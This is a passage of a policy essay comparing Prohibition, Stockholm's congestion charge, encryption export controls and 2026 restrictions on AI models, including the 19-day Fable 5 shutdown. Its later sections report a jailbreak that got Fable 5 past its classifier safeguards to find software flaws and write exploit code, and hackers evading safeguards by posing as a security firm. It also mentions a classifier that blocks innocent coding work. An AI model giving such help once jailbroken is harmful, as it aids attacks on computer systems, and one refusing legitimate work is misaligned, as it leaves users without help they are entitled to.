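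Citizens revise their estimate of θ by averaging what they already believed with what they observe, and giving each a weight. Suppose they start out believing that θ is 0, with a weight of 4, which means they are as confident as if they had already seen four years of evidence. Then comes a violent year that points to a θ of 2, with a weight of 1:

(4 × 0 + 1 × 2) / (4 + 1) = 0.4

After four such years, the estimate is

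(4 × 0 + 4 × 2) / (4 + 4) = 1.0

So even citizens who draw sensible conclusions from every year's figures are only halfway to the truth after four years. Sixteen such years would bring them to 1.6. A government that starts with high public confidence can therefore keep a harmful rule for a long time before even reasonable supporters change their minds.

In the model, a year's weight depends on how strictly the police enforce the ban, because people learn almost nothing about enforcement from murders in a city that barely enforces it. If a lax year has a weight of 0.25 instead of 1, four lax years move the estimate to 0.4, the same as one strict year. So the more power supporters of a ban have over enforcement, the sooner everyone learns how much harm it does. When García-Jimeno simulated cities in which only opponents of alcohol decided how much to spend on police, beliefs changed about two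 years earlier.

### Homicides and votes

The published version attributes a 15% increase in the homicide rate to the enforcement of Prohibition. Supporters had said the ban would reduce crime, so on that aim it was counterproductive.

The 15% depends heavily on the model. In a simpler comparison in the supplement, the estimated homicide rate is two to three per 100,000 people higher in a city's eighth and ninth years under a ban than before it, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no increase. Differences between cities are more convincing. García-Jimeno calls a place "wet" if many of its residents belonged to groups that tended to accept drinking, such as Catholics, Lutherans, immigrants and young adults, and "dry" if few did. Homicide rose more in wet cities, and it also fell more there after repeal, by 4.6 per 100,000 in a city of average wetness but only 0.2 in the driest.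 A nationwide cause, such as the economic recovery after 1933, would not obviously produce that pattern.

Dry cities raised police spending faster in the early years, as one would expect of people who believed in the ban. In the later years wet cities were spending relatively more, even though their residents had never wanted to enforce it. García-Jimeno argues that wet cities could not fight the gangs without also enforcing Prohibition, because the gangs lived off illegal alcohol.

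To see how opinion changed, he compared referendums on alcohol in 1,693 counties before Prohibition with votes late in the period or after it. The anti-Prohibition vote rose by 13 percentage points on average, and the share of counties with a majority for some kind of ban fell from three-quarters to 35%. Most of the change came from wet counties. Many drier counties moved towards Prohibition, which the national average doesn't show. Perhaps the ban worked well in places where few people wanted to drink, or perhaps their residents disapproved of alcohol so strongly that crime elsewhere didn't affect their vote.

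As voters became more pessimistic, they chose weaker local enforcement, which according to García-Jimeno allowed the alcohol market to recover to 60% of its old size. The ban's harms reduced support for it, and the loss of support then made it less effective. But weaker enforcement should also have reduced Prohibition-related violence, removing some of the reason for further opposition. So the process did not necessarily keep getting worse until repeal.

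Two problems make it unclear how much learning explains. First, García-Jimeno shows that the model fits the data much worse if nobody learns, but this only rules out beliefs that never change. People may have changed their minds for reasons other than local homicides. Second, his draft estimates that by 1929 residents of the average city had become less optimistic but still believed that enforcement reduced crime. García-Jimeno suggests that learning looks too slow because people in the model learn only from their own city, when they could also read about murders elsewhere.

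The Great Depression could instead explain the votes, because governments were short of money and legal alcohol would bring in taxes. If so, cities with weaker finances should have turned against the ban more sharply, but García-Jimeno found no clear sign that they did. The test does not rule out a role for federal alcohol taxes or brewery jobs, however, because people in cities with stronger finances could have wanted those just as much.

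### Lost support or lost legitimacy?

In García-Jimeno's model of Prohibition, moral views stay the same, and voters turn against the ban because it causes too many deaths. Strictly, then, the model explains how a rule can lose support because of bad results, but not how it can lose legitimacy because of them.

Comments from the time suggest that both were happening. John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had strongly supported the ban, complained about its results: more drinking and more crime. He also wrote that many of "our best citizens" had openly ignored the ban and that "respect for the law has been greatly lessened", which is much closer to describing a loss of legitimacy. The clearest evidence that people rejected Prohibition as wrongful comes from places like New York City, which had opposed it before it had any results.

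Another of García-Jimeno's simulations suggests that voters reacted to disappointment as much as to crime. In it, citizens know from the beginning how enforcement will affect homicide, and the typical city chooses roughly half as much enforcement. Homicide stays about the same, because a smaller police force also prevents less ordinary crime. But nobody has to change their mind, so the ban might have lasted longer, though voters with accurate expectations might never have adopted it. Lawmakers who exaggerate what a restriction will do may get it passed more easily but see it repealed sooner.

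### Stockholm's trial

In Stockholm, visible results raised support for a rule. Since 2006 the city has charged drivers who cross into or out of its centre on weekdays. This is a mild restriction because it doesn't forbid driving. In the early years a crossing cost 10 to 20 kronor (one to two euros) depending on the time of day, up to 60 kronor a day.

Stockholm's congestion charge began with very little input legitimacy. The city's mayor had promised not to introduce one. According to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, the small Green Party forced a trial anyway as a condition of supporting the national government, and the row that followed made the public even more hostile. TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide* quotes Jonas Eliasson, one of the scheme's designers, remembering it as "the most hated political reform in Sweden's history".

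The trial ran from January to July 2006. Planners had hoped to cut traffic across the boundary by 10 to 15%. After the first month, the reduction settled at around 22% during charging hours, according to *The Stockholm Congestion-Charging Trial 2006*, an online summary of the main study. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012) found in *The Stockholm congestion charges* that the effect had grown slightly by 2011, once they allowed for other influences on traffic.

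Support for Stockholm's congestion charge was 43% just before the trial, according to the Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020). Streetsblog NYC's *Congestion Pricing Was Unpopular in Stockholm Until People Saw It in Action* (2017) puts it below 40%, and slides by Carl J. Hamilton give a starting figure of 20%. The polls may have asked different questions or taken place at different times. In September 2006, after the trial ended, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, and it became permanent in August 2007. Support reached 66% in a poll that year and more than 70% in 2013, according to IBTTA, a trade body for toll operators. Poll answers and referendum votes are not quite comparable, and the size of the initial increase depends on which starting figure is right, but every source shows a rise.

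Travel times improved enough for ordinary people to notice, and *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006*, by Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, calls this "pivotal" to the shift in opinion.

If they are right, what people could see explains much of the contrast with Prohibition. In Stockholm, any driver could notice the benefit within weeks, and the charge was only a euro or two. Under Prohibition, newspapers reported the murders, but people whom the law saved from cirrhosis had no way of knowing it. A rule that does more good than harm could therefore still lose support if the harm is easier to see. Many AI restrictions face this problem, since the people they shut out know what they have lost, but nobody can identify an attack that a restriction prevented.

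### Do people simply get used to rules?

Familiarity might explain the Stockholm charge's growing popularity just as well. People find new rules annoying, then get used to them. If so, the charge would have become more popular even if traffic had hardly changed.

Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, provides some evidence for this. It later introduced its own charge, although it had much less congestion to relieve and its residents depended more on their cars. Support there also rose once the charge began, according to *Swedish Congestion Charges*, a paper for the International Transport Forum. Drivers who had seldom sat in traffic jams had less reason to be grateful for faster journeys, so something else probably helped raise support. But the charge did reduce traffic in Gothenburg, so the city is not a clear test of how people respond to a rule that doesn't work.

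In KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*, Maria Börjesson describes a "feedback loop" in which people who like the charge are more inclined to believe that it works, and vice versa. People's own accounts of why they changed their minds therefore don't settle which came first. A driver who says he supports the charge because traffic has improved may have noticed the improvement only after he stopped resenting the charge.

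Later events are harder to explain by familiarity alone, which should have made support rise or level off in both cities. *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, a comparison of the two over ten years, found that support kept rising in Stockholm but declined in Gothenburg. Drivers' response to the price also grew stronger in Stockholm and weaker in Gothenburg. But this is a comparison of only two cities, and they differed in other ways. Gothenburg's campaign for the charge had presented it as a way to raise money, which Börjesson considered a mistake.

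Prohibition also counts against this explanation. Americans had nearly fourteen years to get used to it, and many counties still turned against it. Familiarity probably softens anger at a new rule, especially one that is easy to follow, but it does not seem to keep people from turning against a rule whose harms keep growing. Some rules, like the interlock, don't last long enough for people to get used to them.

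It matters to lawmakers with an unpopular rule whether people come to accept it mainly by getting used to it or by seeing its results. If familiarity matters more, lawmakers only need to keep the rule in place through the first angry months, but if results matter more, waiting will not help unless the rule brings benefits that people can see. Stockholm's lawmakers did not have to know which was true, because voters had seven months to get used to the congestion charge and see its effects before they voted on it.

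## Encryption export controls and how far past bans carry over to AI

For about two decades before 2000, the US government restricted encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. This software is much closer to an AI model than whisky or a drive into central Stockholm is, because it costs almost nothing to copy, like a file of model weights, and banks want it as much as spies do. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications for the United States, did not want strong encryption to spread abroad.

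*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, traces the conflict to the 1970s, when academics with government research money invented public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. The NSA tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding such work. It then told an engineers' association that a symposium on cryptography would break the rules on arms exports. The press portrayed the agency as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA discussed the problem publicly with universities, which it had not done before. The two sides came to agree that some security review of research was legitimate but should have limits. This is roughly what one would expect from Tyler's argument about fair procedure, though academics are a small group and much easier to consult than a software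 industry.

### Forty-bit keys

Until late 1996, the US government classed encryption products as munitions. Americans could use any encryption at home, but they needed a licence to export strong encryption, and posting it online where foreigners could download it counted as exporting.

The strength of encryption depends largely on the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work of trying them all. From 1992 the US government readily approved the export of mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 computers to break a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. The version sold to Americans had 128-bit keys, and trying them all would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as much work.

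In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. Clipper would probably have been ineffective even with public support. Using the chip was voluntary, so a criminal could buy a different phone, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep the strong encryption while disabling the government's access.

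Programmers, software firms and civil-liberties groups campaigned against the Clipper chip, and 80% of Americans in a 1994 Time/CNN poll opposed it after interviewers explained it to them. Many respondents had presumably never thought about telephone encryption before, so the poll is better evidence of a first reaction than of a settled belief. Almost nobody except the government bought phones with the chip.

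Daniel Bernstein objected to the export controls themselves. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written a short encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995, arguing that computer code is speech and that the government may not require a licence to speak. A district court agreed, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in May 1999 by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew its ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Bernstein's complaint was about legitimacy, because it would have applied equally to a control that worked perfectly.

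The software industry complained instead that foreigners could easily get what American firms were not allowed to sell them. To show this, it sponsored surveys of encryption products made outside the United States, starting in 1993. By June 1999, a team led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University had found 805 such products from 35 countries. At least 167 of the products used strong encryption. The list shows that anyone determined to find strong encryption could probably do so, though it doesn't show how many people used the products or how well they worked.

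In September 1999 the administration announced it would drop most of the controls, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Firms could export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a single technical review. Programmers could post freely available source code online if they notified the government.

### Which failure came first?

Cryptographers and programmers objected to the controls in the 1970s, before there were any results to judge, and again in the early 1990s, when the controls began to affect software they were writing themselves. Vermeer attributes the collapse of the 1979 agreement partly to the government's failure to keep talking to the private sector, which felt excluded from decisions.

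How well the controls worked depends on their aim. Vermeer thinks they very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users got it anyway, and that these may have been the people who most worried the security agencies. Large American firms mostly complied, but the controls lost their effect because users could substitute foreign products, which the controls did not cover.

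Neither failure seems to have been enough on its own to end the export controls. They lasted more than five years after the public rejected Clipper in 1994, and through six years of surveys showing that foreign products were available. The cost of the controls was rising as banks, shops and hospitals moved online and needed encryption that worked across borders. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill to relax them. High cost is a separate problem from legitimacy and effectiveness, but the foreign products made it harder to justify. When a customer abroad bought a strong foreign product instead, an American firm lost the sale and the NSA still could not read the messages.

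If rejection had been the only problem, the courts might have freed source code like Bernstein's and left the controls on finished products in place. Firms would still have lobbied to relax the controls if ineffectiveness had been the only problem, and would probably have succeeded, but later. These are guesses about a single case, and the controls might well have ended for commercial reasons even if both problems had been milder.

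The controls also did damage after they ended, because engineers had built an option for weak, export-grade encryption into technical standards and it remained there. According to Vermeer, that option was still causing security flaws in 2015, and in 2023 researchers connected the same practice to flaws in a radio standard that emergency services use. The controls were meant to keep Americans secure, but they may have made them less secure.

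### The NSA's request of 2026

In December 2026 news organisations reported that the NSA had again tried to slow work on cryptography, this time at AI companies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the government asked them to pause. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times story in which the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates with it.

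Accounts differ on whether all three companies then paused. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said they all had, Anthropic from October and Google from November. VandeHei was unsure that all of them had. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reports that the NSA has disputed the reports and denies slowing AI. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did not mention a pause. They said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

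A request has no legal force, but it can work like a restriction if the companies feel unable to refuse. Stricter measures may follow. Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do.

In the 1990s the NSA wanted to limit a tool that protects messages, but now it wants to limit the discovery of ways to break that protection. Ordinary users have much less reason to object to this, since an attack that nobody knows about leaves their bank accounts safe. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepts the government's authority here, and said on a podcast that it "correctly has decided they get to make" such decisions. This is unusually direct evidence of acceptance from somebody a restriction would bind, although he has reasons to sound agreeable because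 his company needs the government's goodwill.

Researchers are less content. Geo News reports frustration among cryptographers and AI researchers, and some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it is classified. The public has had little chance to form a view, because the arrangement stayed secret for months. VandeHei approves of the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models but likens it to "a secret regulatory regime". The agency won over academics in 1979 by talking to them openly, whereas in 2026 it has shared its proposed rules with the AI companies, and other groups may not accept the rules just because the companies do.

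The main argument against a pause is that it would not work. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, supports careful disclosure of dangerous findings but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people can trust encryption only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories". A pause would therefore hold back defenders while their adversaries carried on. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Castro (2026) also warns, in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, that limits on finding weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed.

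Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries without sharing their work, which supports Goldwasser's view. But both have some of the world's best models and enormous computing power, so their success doesn't show that a much poorer laboratory could do the same.

A Reuters source said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Suppose a Chinese laboratory will find a certain attack 90 days after an American one would have found it without a pause. A 60-day pause would then cut American defenders' warning from 90 days to 30. But it would also delay the point at which spies could steal the discovery, and VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear such a theft. So a pause makes sense if theft is a bigger danger than independent discovery, and backfires otherwise. The 90 days is a rough figure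 for general ability, and the gap in code-breaking could be quite different.

Even 90 days would be short, because Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027. Most organisations will presumably take longer.

### Do technology bans usually fail?

The writer Kevin Kelly argues that bans on technologies are rare and seldom last long. The encryption controls and Prohibition both fit this pattern. If Kelly is right about the record, the prospects for AI restrictions look poor.

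In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that the historical record makes restraint look rarer than it was, because people remember the weapons that spread and overlook the technologies that nobody built. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered ended without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust", and treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. For centuries the English did not pursue mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

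Historians who notice failures more often than successes could greatly underestimate how often attempts to hold back a technology work. Suppose governments tried to hold back a technology in 100 cases and it stayed unbuilt in 60. If historians noticed 36 of the 40 failures but only 12 of the 60 successes, they would calculate a success rate of 25% (12 of 48) instead of 60%.

But an unbuilt technology is evidence of successful restraint only if somebody would otherwise have built it. Many of Maas's examples went unbuilt partly for other reasons. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky, and bureaucratic infighting slowed some weapons programmes. If 45 of the 60 apparent successes would have gone unbuilt anyway, restraint made the difference in 15 of the remaining 55 cases, or 27%, which is almost the same as the biased count. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to disentangle,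 but thinks that treaties, public pressure or concerns about risk were decisive in a few cases.

Counting past cases is therefore a poor way to predict whether a new restriction will work. It is more useful to ask what the successful cases had in common. Maas mentions long development with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He considers all of these weaker or absent for AI.

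Vermeer compares AI with four earlier technologies in a similar way. This table combines two of the characteristics he considers with the outcomes he describes:

| | Hard to enter the field? | Physical things to control? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Ten states acquired weapons, when Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s |
| The internet | Less so over time | Yes | Private bodies set the standards, mostly without government control |
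| Encryption | No | No | Motivated users got it, and the controls collapsed |
| Genetic engineering | No | Yes | Scientists kept to a moratorium in the 1970s, but one broke the rules on editing human embryos in 2018 |

Encryption is the only case with a "no" in both columns, and Vermeer treats it as a warning. Four cases cannot prove a rule, particularly since he chose them because people already cite them in debates about AI. The moratorium on genetic engineering research also shows that acceptance can make up for a field being easy to enter. Leading scientists proposed the moratorium themselves, it was temporary, and about 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on how the research could safely resume.

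AI spans more than one category of technology. Model weights and mathematical discoveries are information, like encryption software, but training a leading model takes chips and data centres, which inspectors can find and count. Vermeer therefore thinks nuclear-style governance might suit dangerous AI that needs large physical resources, but warns against any rule that depends heavily on controlling the spread of software or weights.

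### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Prohibition applied to more than 100 million people, while the NSA's reported request went to two or three companies. When a rule binds so few, mass defiance is impossible and officials can negotiate with everyone concerned, so a legitimacy failure is less likely. Monitoring is also cheaper, which makes an effectiveness failure less likely. But each company matters much more than a single drinker did, and a public refusal by one could undo the arrangement. The advantages of regulating so few also disappear when a rule applies to users. If the NSA limits what commercial customers may ask a model about cryptography, it will need the cooperation of a great many people, some of whom do legitimate security work.

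Copying makes an effectiveness failure more likely, because a single leak can defeat a rule that keeps model weights secret. If n organisations hold a secret file and each has a chance p of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each organisation has a 2% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with three organisations and about 98% with 200. This assumes that leaks are independent, which they would not be if the same spies were targeting every organisation. A rule that a single leak can defeat can work almost perfectly for years and then fail suddenly. After that, it burdens only those who still obey it, which also damages its legitimacy. American software firms were in that position when they could not export encryption software that foreigners could already download.

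Far fewer organisations can supply advanced AI than could supply encryption. A graduate student could write an encryption program alone, so the government had no small group of suppliers to watch. The strongest AI models come from a few companies, which depend on a few makers of advanced chips. This concentration makes export controls less likely to be ineffective, at least while the leading companies stay ahead. Its effect on legitimacy is mixed. A few firms can reach an agreement with the government more easily than thousands can, but outsiders may suspect the firms of protecting their own position. Foreign customers also have more reason to resent the controls, because they have few other suppliers.

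Rapid technical change makes a restriction more likely to be ineffective, even when everybody obeys it. The government set the 40-bit limit to keep exported encryption weak enough to break, but as computers became faster, many people besides the NSA could break it too. An AI limit could fail in the opposite way, because one written around today's strongest model may soon miss cheaper models that can do the same things. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies could do the research that Americans could not. If foreign companies really are only 90 days behind, he may be right within months, whereas the encryption controls took years to fail.

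Fast change can both help and hurt a rule's legitimacy. A short-lived rule may expire before much anger builds up, and companies may accept a two-month pause when they would fight a ten-year one. But officials who want to keep a rule effective have to revise it often, perhaps without time to consult anyone beyond the largest companies. The people it affects then have little chance to get used to one version, or to see whether it works, before officials replace it.

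## Limits on who may use an AI model

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can cut off any user within minutes. Governments have used this control to restrict models without seizing anything, and developers have used it to decide who gets access to a powerful model first.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that OpenAI was collecting and processing personal data illegally through ChatGPT, and ordered it to stop processing the data of users in Italy. ChatGPT could hardly run without that data, so people there lost access the next day. They got it back on April 28, after OpenAI met the authority's demands.

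*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) examines the reaction in 15,005 Italian posts on X from the weeks around the block. Software that classifies the tone of a text rated 34% of posts from before the block as negative, compared with 61% during it and 36% afterwards. The researchers also read a random sample of 750 posts and found 152 that made an argument, 100 against the block and 52 for it.

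The block was clearly unpopular on X, but that doesn't make it illegitimate. In 41 of the 100 critical arguments, users called the block authoritarian or expressed distrust of public institutions. In most of the others, they complained that it would hold back Italian technology and business, or that it was pointless because other companies already had everyone's data. People who post about ChatGPT are probably also keener on it than most Italians. The researchers kept only posts with certain keywords, including "VPN" and "ban", which may have favoured people looking for a way around the block.

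Many people looked for a way around the block. Searches that combined ChatGPT with VPNs rose sharply, and some users posted instructions. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the effect on work in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing censorship rose at the same time, so many of the programmers probably regained access to ChatGPT within days.

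Bolici and colleagues conclude that bans like this one are likely to be both unpopular and ineffective. The evidence for ineffectiveness is weaker than it looks, because the authority wanted OpenAI to handle Italians' data lawfully, not to keep Italians away from ChatGPT. Within four weeks, OpenAI made changes that satisfied the authority. The block therefore seems to have achieved its aim fairly well, although Italians who turned to an insecure free VPN may have exposed their data to someone who would handle it worse than OpenAI.

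### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which the company says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, went to a few trusted partners. Claude Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was open to everyone. Its most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block anything that looks like hacking.

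Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

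Users got no warning. The blogger theahura (2026) writes in *Tech Things* that Fable was writing a computer game for them on a Friday evening when the model became unavailable. They were looking for a fault in their own software when a friend explained that the government had banned Fable.

Lutnick gave no reason for the order in his letter, but Anthropic and unnamed officials later did. They said researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Fable 5 had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told federal officials about the findings.

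The two sides disagree about almost everything that came next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the jailbreak grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known.

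Stan (2026) reported on June 15, in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, that about 100 cybersecurity leaders had demanded that the government reverse the order. Allied governments were also uneasy because losing the models had weakened their cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 26 the Commerce Department let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

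### Accepting the power, rejecting the order

Anthropic obeyed the order and agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It had practical reasons to be polite, since it wanted its models back and was preparing to sell shares to the public, but Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had argued for such a power days before the letter arrived. The company objected that the government had used this power without a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Tyler thought procedural complaints like this mattered most.

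The legal basis of the order was uncertain. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two main weaknesses. First, one of the rules he cited concerns military-intelligence use by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Second, someone who types a question and reads the answer may not have received an export, because she never sees the model's weights or source code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

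The Commerce Department could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the bureau does not count giving a foreigner the runnable version as releasing the source code.

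Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible, because some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But he notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring foreign remote access under export law, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

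Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could return. Anyone appealing the order would have needed the same answers.

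Without published reasons, people guessed at why the order was issued. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman, 2026), a column by the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists three theories. The first is that the order was a response to the jailbreak. The second is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. The third is that the order continued a quarrel with the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit military uses of its models. Anyone who believes the third theory will think the order wrongful even if the jailbreak was serious. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that theory easier to believe by publicly celebrating the order.

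The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes three remedies. The government would publish its criteria for restricting a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, would make a written finding before the export bureau could act. An emergency order would require evidence of "broad, ongoing harm", go to Congress within 48 hours and expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, also wants Congress to define the power to shut down AI models.

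Published criteria and a written finding would have answered many of the complaints made in June. The expiry date would have made no difference, since the order lasted only 19 days. Requiring ongoing harm seems a mistake, because such an order is meant to prevent the first attack. Requiring written evidence of serious and likely harm would protect companies almost as well.

By the strict definition, the order was probably not a legitimacy failure. Nobody openly defied it, and the government lifted it after Anthropic had added safeguards and made promises, so criticism from experts and lawmakers may have done little to end it. Ordinary users' views are also unclear, because Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people but those who spoke up were mostly security professionals, lawyers and politicians.

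Foreign users have a deeper complaint, because better procedures in Washington would still give them no say. A bank in Frankfurt that builds its fraud checks on an American model now knows it could lose the model overnight. Froman expects some countries to prefer weaker models that Washington cannot switch off. If he is right, resentment of this order will make the next one less effective, because fewer foreigners will depend on American models. He made this forecast while the order was still in force.

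### What the shutdown did for security

Lutnick cited rules about military intelligence, but officials and experts discussed the danger that attackers would use Fable 5 to break into computers. Compliance was nearly perfect because Anthropic turned the models off within hours. But the order covered only two models from one company, and attackers could use others.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. All eight models the company tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. The order therefore had almost no effect on access to this ability, because substitutes were available. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the security leaders who signed the open letter made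 the same point.

In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026), Michael Aaron Cody concludes that the order did little for national security, gave OpenAI an advantage and took a good tool from American defenders. He cites a British government test of whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, succeeded more often. So although GPT-5.5 could fully replace Fable 5 for the work in Amazon's report, it was apparently a weaker substitute for long attacks, where Fable 5 without its safeguards would have been most dangerous.

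Cody also argues that a trained model is a file, and that nobody can control a file the way customs officers control chips. That is a good argument about open-weight models, but Fable 5's users never had the file, which was on Anthropic's servers. The government stopped almost all use with one letter. The reversal does not prove that the restriction was unsustainable, because the government got concessions in return for lifting it.

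The strongest defence of the order is that it guarded against a worse jailbreak. The one Amazon found was narrow and unlocked only a specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5, but Anthropic expects that people will eventually find them for models like it. If one turns up every two years on average, the chance of one turning up in a given 19 days is about 2.6%, and nobody could use it while the model is off. That protection may be worth something if the damage would be enormous. But the risk returns when the model is switched back on, so a short shutdown mostly postpones it unless the safeguards improve in the meantime.

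The safeguards improved, though probably not by much. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. The classifier also interrupts more innocent coding work than before. It is disputed whether the order caused even this improvement. Anthropic might have fixed the problem anyway, as companies routinely do with jailbreaks, but if Sacks is right, it had refused to do so.

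Foreign misuse of Anthropic's models was a real danger. In November 2025 the company disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. The tool carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. The hackers got past the safeguards by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. A nationality check would probably not have stopped them, since they could have lied about their nationality too.

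The shutdown also affected defenders. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from the security community, argues that removing the models harmed the whole software ecosystem, and that many of the developers who needed them are not US citizens. Stan reports the experts' warning that a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was filling the gap. There are no public figures on how many flaws went unrepaired because of the shutdown. But because attackers could easily get around the order while defenders mostly obeyed it, the order may have made computers slightly less safe for 19 days.

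The order probably had more effect on other companies than on attackers. OpenAI was due to release GPT-5.6 to everybody on June 26, but it gave the model only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. If the real aim was to make companies cooperate before they release a model, the order worked much better than its effect on hacking suggests.

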